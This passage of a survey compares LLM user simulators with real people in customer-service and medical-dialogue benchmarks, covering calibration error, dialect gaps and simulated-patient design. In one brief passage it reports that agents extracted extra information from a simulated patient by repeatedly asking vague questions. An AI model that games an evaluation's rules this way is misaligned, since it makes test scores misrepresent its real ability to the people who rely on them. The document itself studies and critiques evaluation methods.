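To summarize how closely a simulator resembles people, Zhou and colleagues average six numbers into the User-Sim Index (USI):

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1 - \text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}$$

$D_1$ to $D_4$ are the four behavior scores. ECE is the calibration error, here on a scale from 0 to 1. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's, with 100 meaning identical.

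| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, compared with other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 73.7 | 0.111 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 72.1 | 0.172 | 73.5 |
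| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 75.1 | 0.101 | 61.7 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, well below the 92.7 for people. The human score may be slightly too high, because its ratings component of 97.4 means that people's ratings differed by less than 3 percent of the scale on average, even though each person had a separate conversation with the agent. If people's ratings had matched each other only as well as the simulators' ratings matched people's, the human score would still be about 89.

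Stronger models are not reliably better simulators. Zhou and colleagues compared the index with each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The index rose with the rating only within the GPT series, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 13 points higher on the index than the much newer Gemini-3.1-Pro, and Claude-3-Haiku, a small model, scored slightly higher than Claude-Opus-4.

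The six components also measure quite different things. Claude-3.7-Sonnet has one of the lowest index values, but its calibration error is the same as that between groups of people. It would be a better choice than GPT-5.1 for estimating only the agent's success rate with people, even though GPT-5.1 behaves far more like a person.

To see whether the index depends on the agent, Zhou and colleagues tested five simulators with an agent built on Gemini-3.1-Pro. The order of the five barely changed, but GPT-3.5-turbo's calibration error, one component of the index, fell from 0.339 to 0.105. Zhou and colleagues had human conversations only with the GPT-5.2 agent, so the second figure compares simulated users' results with the Gemini agent to real people's results with the GPT-5.2 agent. It is therefore little evidence of how well GPT-3.5-turbo simulates people. The drop does show that a calibration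 error applies to a particular pair of agent and simulator and can't be carried over to a new agent.

### Success rates with people and with simulators

The GPT-5.2 agent solved 63.6 percent of the tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the 27 general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favorable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who give all their information at once, keep cooperating when errors occur and never get really annoyed.

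That 14-point increase is the largest in the study, and most of the general-purpose simulators came closer to the human figure. The agent's overall success rate with a simulator can't differ from its rate with people by more than the simulator's calibration error, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in the overall rate but not in the calibration error. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's success rate was therefore within about 10 points of the human figure. The calibration error was below 0.13 for 19 of the 27 general-purpose simulators. Groups of people differed from one another by 0.081, so part of even these errors is ordinary variation.

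Newer simulators may match real customers less closely. The agent's success rate rose above 80 percent with the frontier simulators tested by Phan and colleagues, though perhaps partly because the agent was stronger. Weak simulators can lower the success rate instead. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, reused 483 of the human conversations and reran the tasks with other simulators and a GPT-5.2 agent. The agent succeeded in 61 percent of the human conversations, 70 percent of those with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer, and 40 percent of those with the small Llama 3.1 8B.

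### Fewer tasks, more kinds of people

The other human study, by Seshadri and colleagues, covers only 18 retail tasks but a wider range of people. The agent was GPT-4o. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the retail set five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They sorted the tasks into six difficulty levels by number of successful runs, from zero to five, and took three from each level. The simulated success rate on the chosen tasks is therefore 50 percent because of how they were selected.

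The researchers recruited eight groups of about 40 people and one group of 22. Six groups were in the United States, where White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) were each divided into three age bands. The other three were adults aged 18 to 34 in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each person attempted two tasks from the three harder levels and two from the three easier levels. The researchers removed names and personality hints, such as "You are detail-oriented", from the instructions and gave every customer an e-mail address to start the conversation with.

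| Age | Group | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| 18–34 | US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| 18–34 | India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| 18–34 | Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| 18–34 | Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| 35–54 | US, Standard American English | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| 35–54 | US, AAVE | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| 55+ | US, Standard American English | 52.1% | 14.5 |
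| 55+ | US, AAVE | 33.4% | 20.5 |

For all US participants together, the success rate was 45.2 percent and the calibration error 15.1 points. Seshadri and colleagues define the calibration error as

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}} \right|$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level *i* and $w_i$ is that level's share of the human conversations. At the hardest level, the agent succeeded in 0 percent of the simulated conversations and 30.8 percent of those with US participants, a gap of 30.8 points. At the fourth level, the rates were 60 and 39.0 percent, a gap of 21.0. Each level has a weight of roughly one sixth, so these two contribute (30.8 + 21.0)/6, or 8.6 of the 15.1 points. The gaps at the other four levels must average about 10 points. Since the overall human rate was below 50 percent, the agent must have done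 worse with people in nearly all of these cases.

The agent's success rate was 39.4 percent with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) and 50.6 percent with speakers of Standard American English. After accounting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the odds of success were still about 1.8 times as high for the Standard American English group. The agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as the item to exchange, in 39.0 percent of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2 percent of those with the other group. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because all the AAVE speakers it recruited were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White.

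The evidence about age is weaker. The AAVE group's success rate falls by 7.6 points from the youngest age group to the oldest, but the oldest has only 22 people, so the drop could be due to chance. The gap of almost 19 points between the two dialect groups among people over 55 is much too large to be due to chance. Among the younger groups, the differences between countries were not statistically significant.

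The calibration error is 20.3 points for AAVE speakers and 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English, which makes simulated customers look like a much poorer substitute for AAVE speakers. Much of this difference follows from AAVE speakers' lower success rate. Every group is compared with the same simulated results, which average 50 percent, so AAVE speakers' rate of 39.4 percent means their calibration error must be at least about 10 points.

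### The gap on the hardest tasks

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that testing with simulated customers underestimates the agent's performance on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) repeats this conclusion in arguing that miscalibration is "a measured fact rather than a theoretical concern".

However, the researchers sorted the tasks by the same five simulated runs that they later compared with people. Suppose the agent has a true success rate of 20 percent on some task with the simulated customer. The chance that it fails all five runs is

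$$(1 - 0.2)^5 = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

About a third of such tasks would end up in the hardest group with a recorded success rate of zero. In a new set of runs, even with the same simulator, the agent would solve some of them. This is regression to the mean, in which a group picked for an extreme result usually looks less extreme the next time.

The size of the effect depends on how true success rates vary across tasks. If all rates from 0 to 100 percent are equally common, a task with *k* successes in five runs has an expected true rate of $(k+1)/7$.

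| Successes in five runs | Recorded rate | Expected true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% |
| 1 | 20% | 29% |
| 2 | 40% | 43% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | 80% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 86% |

The estimate for the hardest tasks doesn't depend heavily on the assumption of equal spread. A spread that reproduces the GPT-4o agent's published τ-bench retail scores, for both a single run and eight runs in a row, also gives an expected success rate of 14 percent for tasks with no successes.

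So a repeat of the simulation would have shown about 14 of the 31 points at the hardest level. The remaining 17 points may be real, but they come from only three tasks. If people were no easier or harder for the agent than the simulator, three tasks chosen in this way would average more than 30.8 percent only about 3 times in 100. This suggests a real difference, but it is weak support for a general rule about hard tasks. The gap at the fourth level hardly changes, since the expected rate there is 57 percent rather than 60. At the easiest level, where the researchers found that simulators overestimated success in every country, the sorting again accounts for about 14 points.

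The same problem inflates the overall calibration error. Assuming equal spread, even a simulator that matched people perfectly on every task would have an expected calibration error of about 11 points in this design, because of the sorting and chance differences in which three tasks fall into each level. The error for speakers of Standard American English was only slightly higher, at 11.7 points, but for AAVE speakers it was 20.3 points.

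The researchers could have removed the bias by running the same 18 tasks five more times in simulation, then using the old runs to sort the tasks and the new ones for the comparison. Zhou and colleagues largely avoid the problem by averaging each task's success rate over all 31 simulators, so luck affects the difficulty labels much less.

### Failures that the customer causes

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind, matched for difficulty, and decided who was responsible.

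| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

They attribute the people's errors to ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance with the instructions. A developer who studied only failures with simulated customers would focus on how the agent carries out requests and might miss its trouble finding out what the customer wants.

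Some of these errors come from the role-play, though. The participants were paid to pursue someone else's wishes, which they read from a screen and could misread. A real shopper who wants to exchange two things may forget to mention one, but can't misread their own wishes. The participants also had nothing to lose if a refund went to the wrong card, so they had less reason to check the agent's work or get angry about it than a real customer would, and even less than the parents in Chen's study, who were deciding whether to spend their own money.

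Real people seem to have caused far fewer of the failures in Zhou and colleagues' data. Kantharuban and Mueller used GPT-5.6 Terra to classify those failures by cause, and it attributed 21 percent to the customer. Their other figures imply that the agent caused about half and that most of the rest came from technical problems, such as reaching the conversation's length limit. A researcher corrected only one of the last 100 labels reviewed, though people tend to accept a proposed label when they see it.

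The gap between 21 and 62 percent probably has several causes. Zhou and colleagues had already discarded conversations in which the participant played the role badly, which removed many failures caused by customers. Kantharuban and Mueller counted technical faults separately, and the two studies used different agents. The share of failures caused by customers therefore depends heavily on which participants the researchers keep and how they define an error.

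Excluding failures caused by customers or technical problems raises the agent's success rate from 61 to 75 percent in conversations with people, and from 70 to 81 percent in conversations with GPT-5.4 Mini as the customer. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 6, so part of it may come from people's mistakes rather than from more demanding behavior. Kantharuban and Mueller caution that excluding these failures removes different tasks from each set of conversations, so the two adjusted rates aren't strictly comparable.

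### Whether simulated customers make the test easier

Both studies found that agents usually do better with simulated customers than with people. The advantage reached 14 points in Zhou and colleagues' study. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, agents' success rate with simulated customers was about 5 points higher than with US participants, but slightly lower than with speakers of Standard American English. Small changes to the prompt of the same GPT-4o simulator moved the success rate between 46.7 and 55.6 percent, so a 5-point difference means little by itself.

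On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded with the GPT-4o customer about 68 percent of the time, so the sample of 18, with equal numbers from each difficulty level, also contained too many hard tasks. The hardest level makes up a sixth of the sample and is the only one at which people clearly raised the agent's score. In a sample that reflected the full benchmark, the simulator's advantage would probably have been larger. This helps to reconcile the two studies, because a simulated customer can make most tasks easier and a few harder, so its average effect depends on the mix of tasks.

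In both studies, the simulated customers' manner differed from real people's in the same direction. Seshadri and colleagues found polite phrases in 39.2 percent of the simulator's messages and 19.9 percent of people's, and questions in 18.8 percent of the simulator's and 9.8 percent of people's. The conversations were similar in length, with about 15 or 16 turns and 12 or 13 words per customer message. When Seshadri and colleagues limited only the simulator's politeness, the agent's success rate fell from 50.0 to 46.7 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance. Neither study varied the number of questions on its own.

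The benchmark may favor simulators. Yao and colleagues refined its instructions by reading simulated conversations, which catches wordings that confuse a language model but may miss ones that confuse people. Later audits found errors in the tasks and their stored answers. If a stored answer is wrong, the agent fails with both human and simulated customers, which makes the difference between them look smaller. But if an instruction has two reasonable readings and the stored answer accepts only the one that models nearly always choose, the agent scores lower with human customers.

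Each study used a single agent to compare people with simulators, and both were limited to English-language customer service. Zhou and colleagues had only three people attempt each task, which is enough for averages over 165 tasks but too few to reliably judge any particular one. These results don't justify a fixed correction, such as subtracting 14 points from every simulated score.

### What customers thought of the agent

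Zhou and colleagues surveyed their participants, so the automatic reward can be compared with the customers' own opinions. Participants reported whether the agent had completed the task, partly completed it, failed, or correctly explained that the shop's policy didn't allow it. They also rated the agent's efficiency, its questions, how human it seemed, how smoothly the conversation went and their willingness to use it again, and gave an overall score from 1 to 5.

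The reward hardly predicted these answers. Participants considered the task successful in 70.6 percent of the conversations with a reward of 0. They judged 33 percent of the conversations with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were nearly the same whether or not the agent had earned the reward.

The reward and the survey measure different things, so a low correlation between them doesn't mean that the reward is wrong. Customers can't see the database, so they may believe an agent that claims to have done something it hasn't. They may also be pleased with a result that the company would reject. In a conversation that Kantharuban and Mueller reproduce, a customer falsely said that the airline had cancelled a flight, and the agent refunded $124 without checking. The customer got what they asked for, but the grader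 correctly recorded a failure. A correct refusal can also earn a reward of 1 and leave the customer without what they wanted. The agent received the reward in 81 percent of the cases in which participants said that policy had prevented success.

A language model can't yet replace people in answering the survey. Zhou and colleagues looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was about average for the simulators. It rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-step scale from "no" to "yes", a difference of 55 percent of the range. It also overestimated willingness to use the agent again by 0.83 points on a five-step scale, and the overall score by 18 percent of the range. But it rated task success 0.15 points lower than people did. An agent tuned to the model's ratings could therefore score well while real customers found it robotic.

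### Trying to close the gap with a prompt

Researchers can try to correct known differences between a simulator and real people by changing the simulator's instructions. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 25 airline and 25 retail tasks. They used a new persona prompt to instruct it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

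| Measure | People | Default prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
| Requests for clarification | 0.8% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Uncertain messages | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Changes of request or approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
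| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulator less polite and less likely to reveal everything at the start. But the simulator expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, whereas with the default prompt it had done so about as often as they did. It also showed less emotion, even though the prompt asked for frustration, and the agent's success rates moved further from those with people. This was a test of one prompt for one model on 50 tasks, so it doesn't rule out that a better prompt could work. It does show that giving several instructions at once can have side effects.

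Seshadri and colleagues also tried a smaller change, limiting the simulator to one or two polite phrases per conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Eleven of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which the researchers take as a sign of sensitivity to the prompt. But about 9 would be expected to differ between two sets of five runs with the same prompt, even if the easiest and hardest tasks never moved. Giving the simulator a name and city from a particular country also had mixed results, reducing the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants and increasing it by 8.6 for Kenyan ones.

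Kantharuban and Mueller found that a simulator can become more human-like while giving a less accurate estimate of how often an agent succeeds with real people. They tested the personas that Chopra and colleagues had evolved to resemble real customers, with GPT-5.4 Mini as the user model. A judge model could nearly always distinguish the default simulator from a person, but did so much less reliably with these personas. The agent succeeded with 61 percent of real people, 70 percent of the default simulated customers, and 39 percent of the evolved personas.

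Their own method turns a person's finished conversation into instructions about how that person behaves, which the simulator follows while attempting the same task. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the agent's success rate was 70 percent, no closer to the human figure than with the default prompt. They also checked whether the agent succeeded and failed in the same conversations as it had with the original people, using a score that averages accuracy on successes and failures (macro-F1). The best of three user models scored 0.62, compared with about 0.49 for a coin toss. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because the same person might succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

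## Simulated patients in medical dialogue tests

In most medical dialogue tests, the agent plays the doctor and the simulator plays the patient. The agent asks questions and then names a diagnosis, which a program or another language model compares with the diagnosis recorded for the case. A simulated patient has an easier role than a τ-bench customer, because it rarely has preferences to weigh or actions to approve. It affects the agent's score mainly through the facts it gives and how clearly it gives them.

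### Turning a case record into a patient

The designer of a simulated patient starts with a case record, such as a hospital file or an exam question, and removes the diagnosis. The designer then has to divide the record into facts, decide which facts the patient reveals in response to a question, and decide what the patient says when the record doesn't contain the answer.

*MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl et al., 2026) converted 1,387 exam cases into records with 24 slots each. GPT-4o filled in the slots, and three resident physicians corrected them against the original text. In the record of a 55-year-old man with emphysema, the tobacco slot contains "smokes 1.5 packs of cigarettes a day", and another slot lists breathlessness after a few steps. The slots for family history and allergies contain only "NA". The simulator receives the whole record except the diagnosis and is prompted to use nothing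 else.

*MediQ*, a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024, divides the patient's record into single statements, and its simulated patient can answer by picking the statements that fit the question. *AgentClinic*, by Schmidgall and colleagues, divides the record by who would know each fact. It gives the simulated patient the symptoms and history, while a separate language model reports test results when the doctor orders a test.

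The State Aware Patient Simulator (SAPS) doesn't divide the record in advance. Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, designed it to look up the relevant passage at every turn:

1. A language model sorts the agent's latest message into one of five kinds: a medical question, advice, a demand for a physical action, an unrelated topic, or the end of the consultation.
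2. If the message is a question or advice, the model decides whether it is specific or vague.
3. If it is specific, the model searches the record for a matching passage and copies it out.
4. The model then writes the patient's reply from that passage, the rule for this kind of message, and the conversation so far.

Together with the agent's opening message, this gives ten kinds of message, each with its own rule:

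| Agent's message | Patient's reply |
|---|---|
| Opening greeting | Gives the main complaint |
| Specific question, answer in the record | Gives the matching information |
| Specific question, no answer in the record | Denies it or expresses uncertainty |
| Vague question | Asks for a more specific question |
| Specific advice, result in the record | Reports the result |
| Specific advice, no result in the record | Accepts the advice or says there is no result |
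| Vague advice | Asks for more specific advice |
| Demand for a physical action | Points out that the consultation is online |
| Unrelated topic | Returns to the medical problem |
| End of the consultation | Doesn't reply |

In the last step of SAPS, the model receives only the passage it needs, so it can't disclose the rest of the record. The simulators in τ-bench and MedRoundsQA have all the information in their prompts and must withhold it. SAPS can still disclose too much if the search copies too long a passage.

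An agent can also get test results by advising the patient to have a test. In one published conversation, the simulated patient had a sore growth on the outer ear. When the agent recommended a specialist and a scan, the patient replied with the findings of an MRI already in the record.

Liao and colleagues added the rule about vague questions because agents were getting more information from the simulated patient by asking such questions repeatedly. The rule prevents this but makes the patient less lifelike. One of their examples of a vague question is "Where do you feel uncomfortable?", which a real patient would answer. An agent that opens with broad questions, as many doctors do, therefore wastes turns.

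### Questions that the record can't answer

No record covers every question an agent might ask, and the patient's reply to a question it doesn't cover can mislead the agent. If the patient says "no" instead of "I don't know", the agent gets evidence against a possibility that should have stayed open. In the conversation about the ear, the agent asked whether the growth had become larger or harder. SAPS found nothing about this in the record, but the patient still gave the reassuring answer that there had been no noticeable change. The agent later called the growth probably benign. Liao and colleagues' measure of honesty wouldn't detect this problem, because it counts such a reply as honest if it contains any word from a list of negative words.

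Answering "no" by default isn't absurd, since doctors tend to write down the symptoms that matter. Suppose that 30 percent of patients with some disease have a particular symptom, that the record mentions it in 80 percent of those cases, and that it never mentions the symptom's absence. If the record is silent, the probability that the patient has the symptom is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7} \approx 0.08$$

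A simulator that answers "no" to a question of this kind would be wrong 8 percent of the time, so over ten independent questions, the chance of at least one false denial would be more than half.

MedRoundsQA has conflicting rules for symptoms that are missing from the patient's record. The simulated patient's prompt says to answer "I am not sure about that." But when Mohamed and colleagues tested which user model followed the record best, they counted "No" as the right answer, so a simulator that followed its prompt would have lost points.

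### Patients who are hard to understand

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent's accuracy depends on the way patients communicate. It defined six kinds of communication problem, or "noise", each with five levels from 0 (ideal) to 4 (extreme).

| Noise type | Level 0 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Gives exact dates and times | Has major gaps and may confuse the order of events |
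| Health literacy | Uses correct medical terms | Uses very basic words and points vaguely at the body |
| Emotional state | Reports symptoms calmly | Expects the worst and exaggerates every symptom |
| Communication style | Answers directly | Constantly changes the subject |
| Social and cultural barriers | Shares everything | At first denies alcohol or drug use |
| Fixed beliefs | Is open to any diagnosis | Insists on a self-diagnosis |

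The 300 cases came from a synthetic collection and from real emergency department records. Each patient in the main experiment had two kinds of noise, at levels 1 to 3. Llama-3.1-70B played all the patients, and seven open models each served as the agent.

| Agent | Accuracy with ideal patients | Accuracy with noisy patients | Drop in points | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
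| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

The seven agents' accuracy fell by 15.3 to 24.5 points. The small models lost more than the large ones, but the ranking of the agents stayed the same. With Qwen-2.5-72B as the agent, accuracy fell by 9.7 points with one kind of noise, 15.3 with two, and 18.0 with three.

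A simulator told to act confused may invent symptoms, which would make a case impossible to diagnose. VeriSim therefore checks each reply before the agent receives it. It splits the reply into individual medical claims and compares them with the patient's record, using a large medical vocabulary to find related terms. This allows "my blood pressure pill" for a patient who takes metoprolol, but not "my diabetes pill" for one without diabetes. If a claim fails, the simulator rewrites the reply up to twice, then gives a neutral answer if it still fails. The rate of invented symptoms was 24.2 percent with no check, 17.8 percent with a simpler prompt-based check, and 6.7 percent with the full procedure.

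The drop in accuracy comes partly from what the patient says, not only from the patient's manner. A patient who denies drinking gives the agent false information, and one who muddles the order of events may do so too. The check blocks inventions but allows omissions that fit the patient's noise settings. Mansouri and colleagues acknowledge that withheld information and irrelevant additions contribute to the drop. The ideal patient is also unusually helpful, since at level 0 it is told to say "epigastric pain" and not "stomach ache". Part of the drop is therefore the difference between a patient who uses textbook terms and an ordinary one.

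Many of the errors look avoidable. In 43.6 percent of the failures that the researchers analyzed, the patient's digressions led the agent to the wrong diagnosis. A patient with pneumonia, for example, might ramble about a family trip and prompt the agent to look for a travel-related infection. In 38.2 percent, the agent didn't clarify an everyday expression such as "sugar problems", though a single follow-up question might have been enough. In the rest, it settled on a diagnosis too early.

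Like the τ-bench results with difficult customers, these results measure how sensitive performance is to user behavior and don't estimate how well the systems would perform with real patients. Every noisy patient had two communication problems, and the researchers chose their severity without measuring how common each level is in a clinic.

### What the patient takes away

Some medical agents have to teach patients instead of diagnosing them. In *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the agent explains the diagnosis, medicines, follow-up appointments and warning signs to a patient who is about to leave hospital. Llama-3.3-70B plays the patient in 320 cases based on real hospital records. Each patient has a level of education, low or high health literacy, a good or poor memory of their medical history, and one of five personalities. Health literacy determines how well the patient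 can interpret medical information and use the plan to care for themselves. A second language model monitors the simulated patient and corrects it if it breaks character.

After the conversation, the researchers remove the medical details from the simulated patient's prompt, so that it has to rely on what the agent said. The patient then answers six questions about the discharge plan. Another model grades each answer as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0), and the average is the simulated comprehension score.

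GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, 0.72, but scored 0.80 with neutral patients and 0.53 with distrustful ones. All eight agents scored lowest with distrustful patients and second lowest with anxious ones, but the size of the effect varied. The small model Qwen3-4B scored between 0.51 and 0.59 with all five personalities. Each personality appears in 64 different cases, spread evenly over 16 areas of medicine, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as GPT-5.5's.

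However, the gap may overstate how much worse GPT-5.5 taught distrustful patients. Its scores on a separate checklist of topics covered varied less, from 0.64 with distrustful patients to 0.73 with patients who play down their illness. The simulator also keeps its personality while it answers the six questions. Jang and colleagues report that the low scores with distrustful patients arose mostly because the patient couldn't restate its diagnosis. The simulator can see the whole conversation, so it may have failed either because the agent never explained the diagnosis or because the simulator was still acting distrustful. Giving the same conversations and questions to a neutral reader would help separate these explanations.

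### Changing the model behind the patient

MedRoundsQA found that changing the model that played the patient had almost no effect on the agent's accuracy. With GPT-4o as the agent, accuracy on 100 cases was 30 percent when DeepSeek-Chat played the patient, 31 percent when GPT-4o did and 29 percent when Claude did. In a similar test in customer service, changing the user model shifted one agent's retail score by almost 30 points.

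The test was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose the agent's result differed between two simulators in 20 of the 100 cases. The difference in accuracy would then have a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{20}}{100} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 points, so a true difference of 7 or 8 points could easily go unnoticed.

GPT-4o was also a poor choice of agent for this test. In the main experiment, its questions brought out only 10.2 percent of the information in the records, the lowest share among fifteen agents, so the simulated patient could hardly affect the result. The simulator also can't change the examination findings, which the agent receives directly from the record.

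The patient's persona had a larger effect. Mohamed and colleagues gave the same cases to patients with six levels of education, from illiterate to medically trained, and accuracy rose by about 7 to 8 points from the lowest level to the highest. They attribute this to communication style because the underlying record stays the same, but the persona also affects how much of that record the agent receives. The prompt calls for one to three sentences per answer from a patient with elementary education and five to eight from a medically trained one. It also allows the medically trained patient to suggest possible diagnoses, although the general rules forbid all patients from drawing medical conclusions.

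The disclosure rule may plausibly matter more than the user model. If the patient may use only the record, and a rule determines which facts each question releases, different models will give the agent roughly the same information in different words. The man with emphysema will say he smokes a pack and a half a day when asked whether he smokes, whichever model plays him. If the doctor asks about his lifestyle in general, the disclosure rule determines whether he mentions smoking and drinking, mentions only one of them, or asks what the doctor means.

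Small changes in disclosure can compound when a diagnosis requires several facts. If it requires *m* facts and the agent obtains each independently with probability *q*, its chance of obtaining all of them is $q^m$. With three facts, lowering *q* from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces that chance from 73 to 34 percent. Replacing the user model while keeping the disclosure rule would change *q* much less, provided both models follow the rule.

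That condition is easier to meet with a simulated patient than with a simulated customer, because the patient only has to find the relevant fact and report it. All three user models in the MedRoundsQA test were also strong, and a small model might have broken the rules more often.

VeriSim provides limited support for this explanation. When Mansouri and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-70B with Qwen-2.5-72B, both to play the patient and to check its replies, the rate of invented symptoms rose only from 6.7 to 7.1 percent. But they compared the quality of the simulated patients, not how accurate the agents were when talking to them. A direct test would run the same cases with several user models, each under several disclosure rules.

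### The Oxford trial

The tests described so far involved no real people. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a large randomized trial with people, which the University of Oxford-led team then repeated with simulated participants.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and a sudden bleed around the brain. They agreed on the best of five courses of action for each scenario: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors read the scenarios without knowing the intended answers and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

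The 1,298 participants were UK adults recruited through Prolific between August and October 2024. Each handled up to two scenarios as if they were the patient. They had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website. Each group provided 600 responses.

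The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. The table shows how often each model, working alone, named at least one relevant condition and chose the right course of action, and how often it mentioned a relevant condition when talking with a participant.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Right course of action, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned to participants |
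|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |
| Average | 94.9% | 56.3% | 68.6% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent. They were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

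Accuracy on conditions fell from 94.9 percent when the model had the full scenario to 68.6 percent when it talked with a participant. It fell by at least another 34 points between what the model mentioned and what the participant wrote down.

Part of the first drop came from incomplete descriptions. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 of the opening messages left out necessary information. In 7 of these 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain bleed in very similar words, but one received the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

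The participants' answers help explain the second drop. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones from the suggestions.

The participants were paid £2.25 to act out scenarios and weren't worrying about their own symptoms. Some may have chosen a course of action and written down only the first condition that came to mind, which would exaggerate the second drop. But this doesn't explain why the control group did better, because it had the same task and pay.

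### The same experiment with simulated participants

Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They instructed it to play a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language, keep its messages short, and not invent symptoms. The simulated participant talked to one of the three models and then answered the same two questions. They ran each combination of model and scenario ten times, for a total of 300 conversations.

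| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The simulated participants outperformed real ones by more than 26 points at identifying conditions and more than 13 at choosing a course of action. On the second task, they did at least as well as the models alone. GPT-4o may have relied on its own medical knowledge there, since prompting it to ignore that knowledge doesn't remove it.

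A simulator that is always too optimistic could still be useful if it identified the scenarios that people find hard. To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line for each model across the ten scenarios:

$$\text{human accuracy} = a + b \times \text{simulated accuracy}$$

| Model | *b* for course of action | *b* for conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
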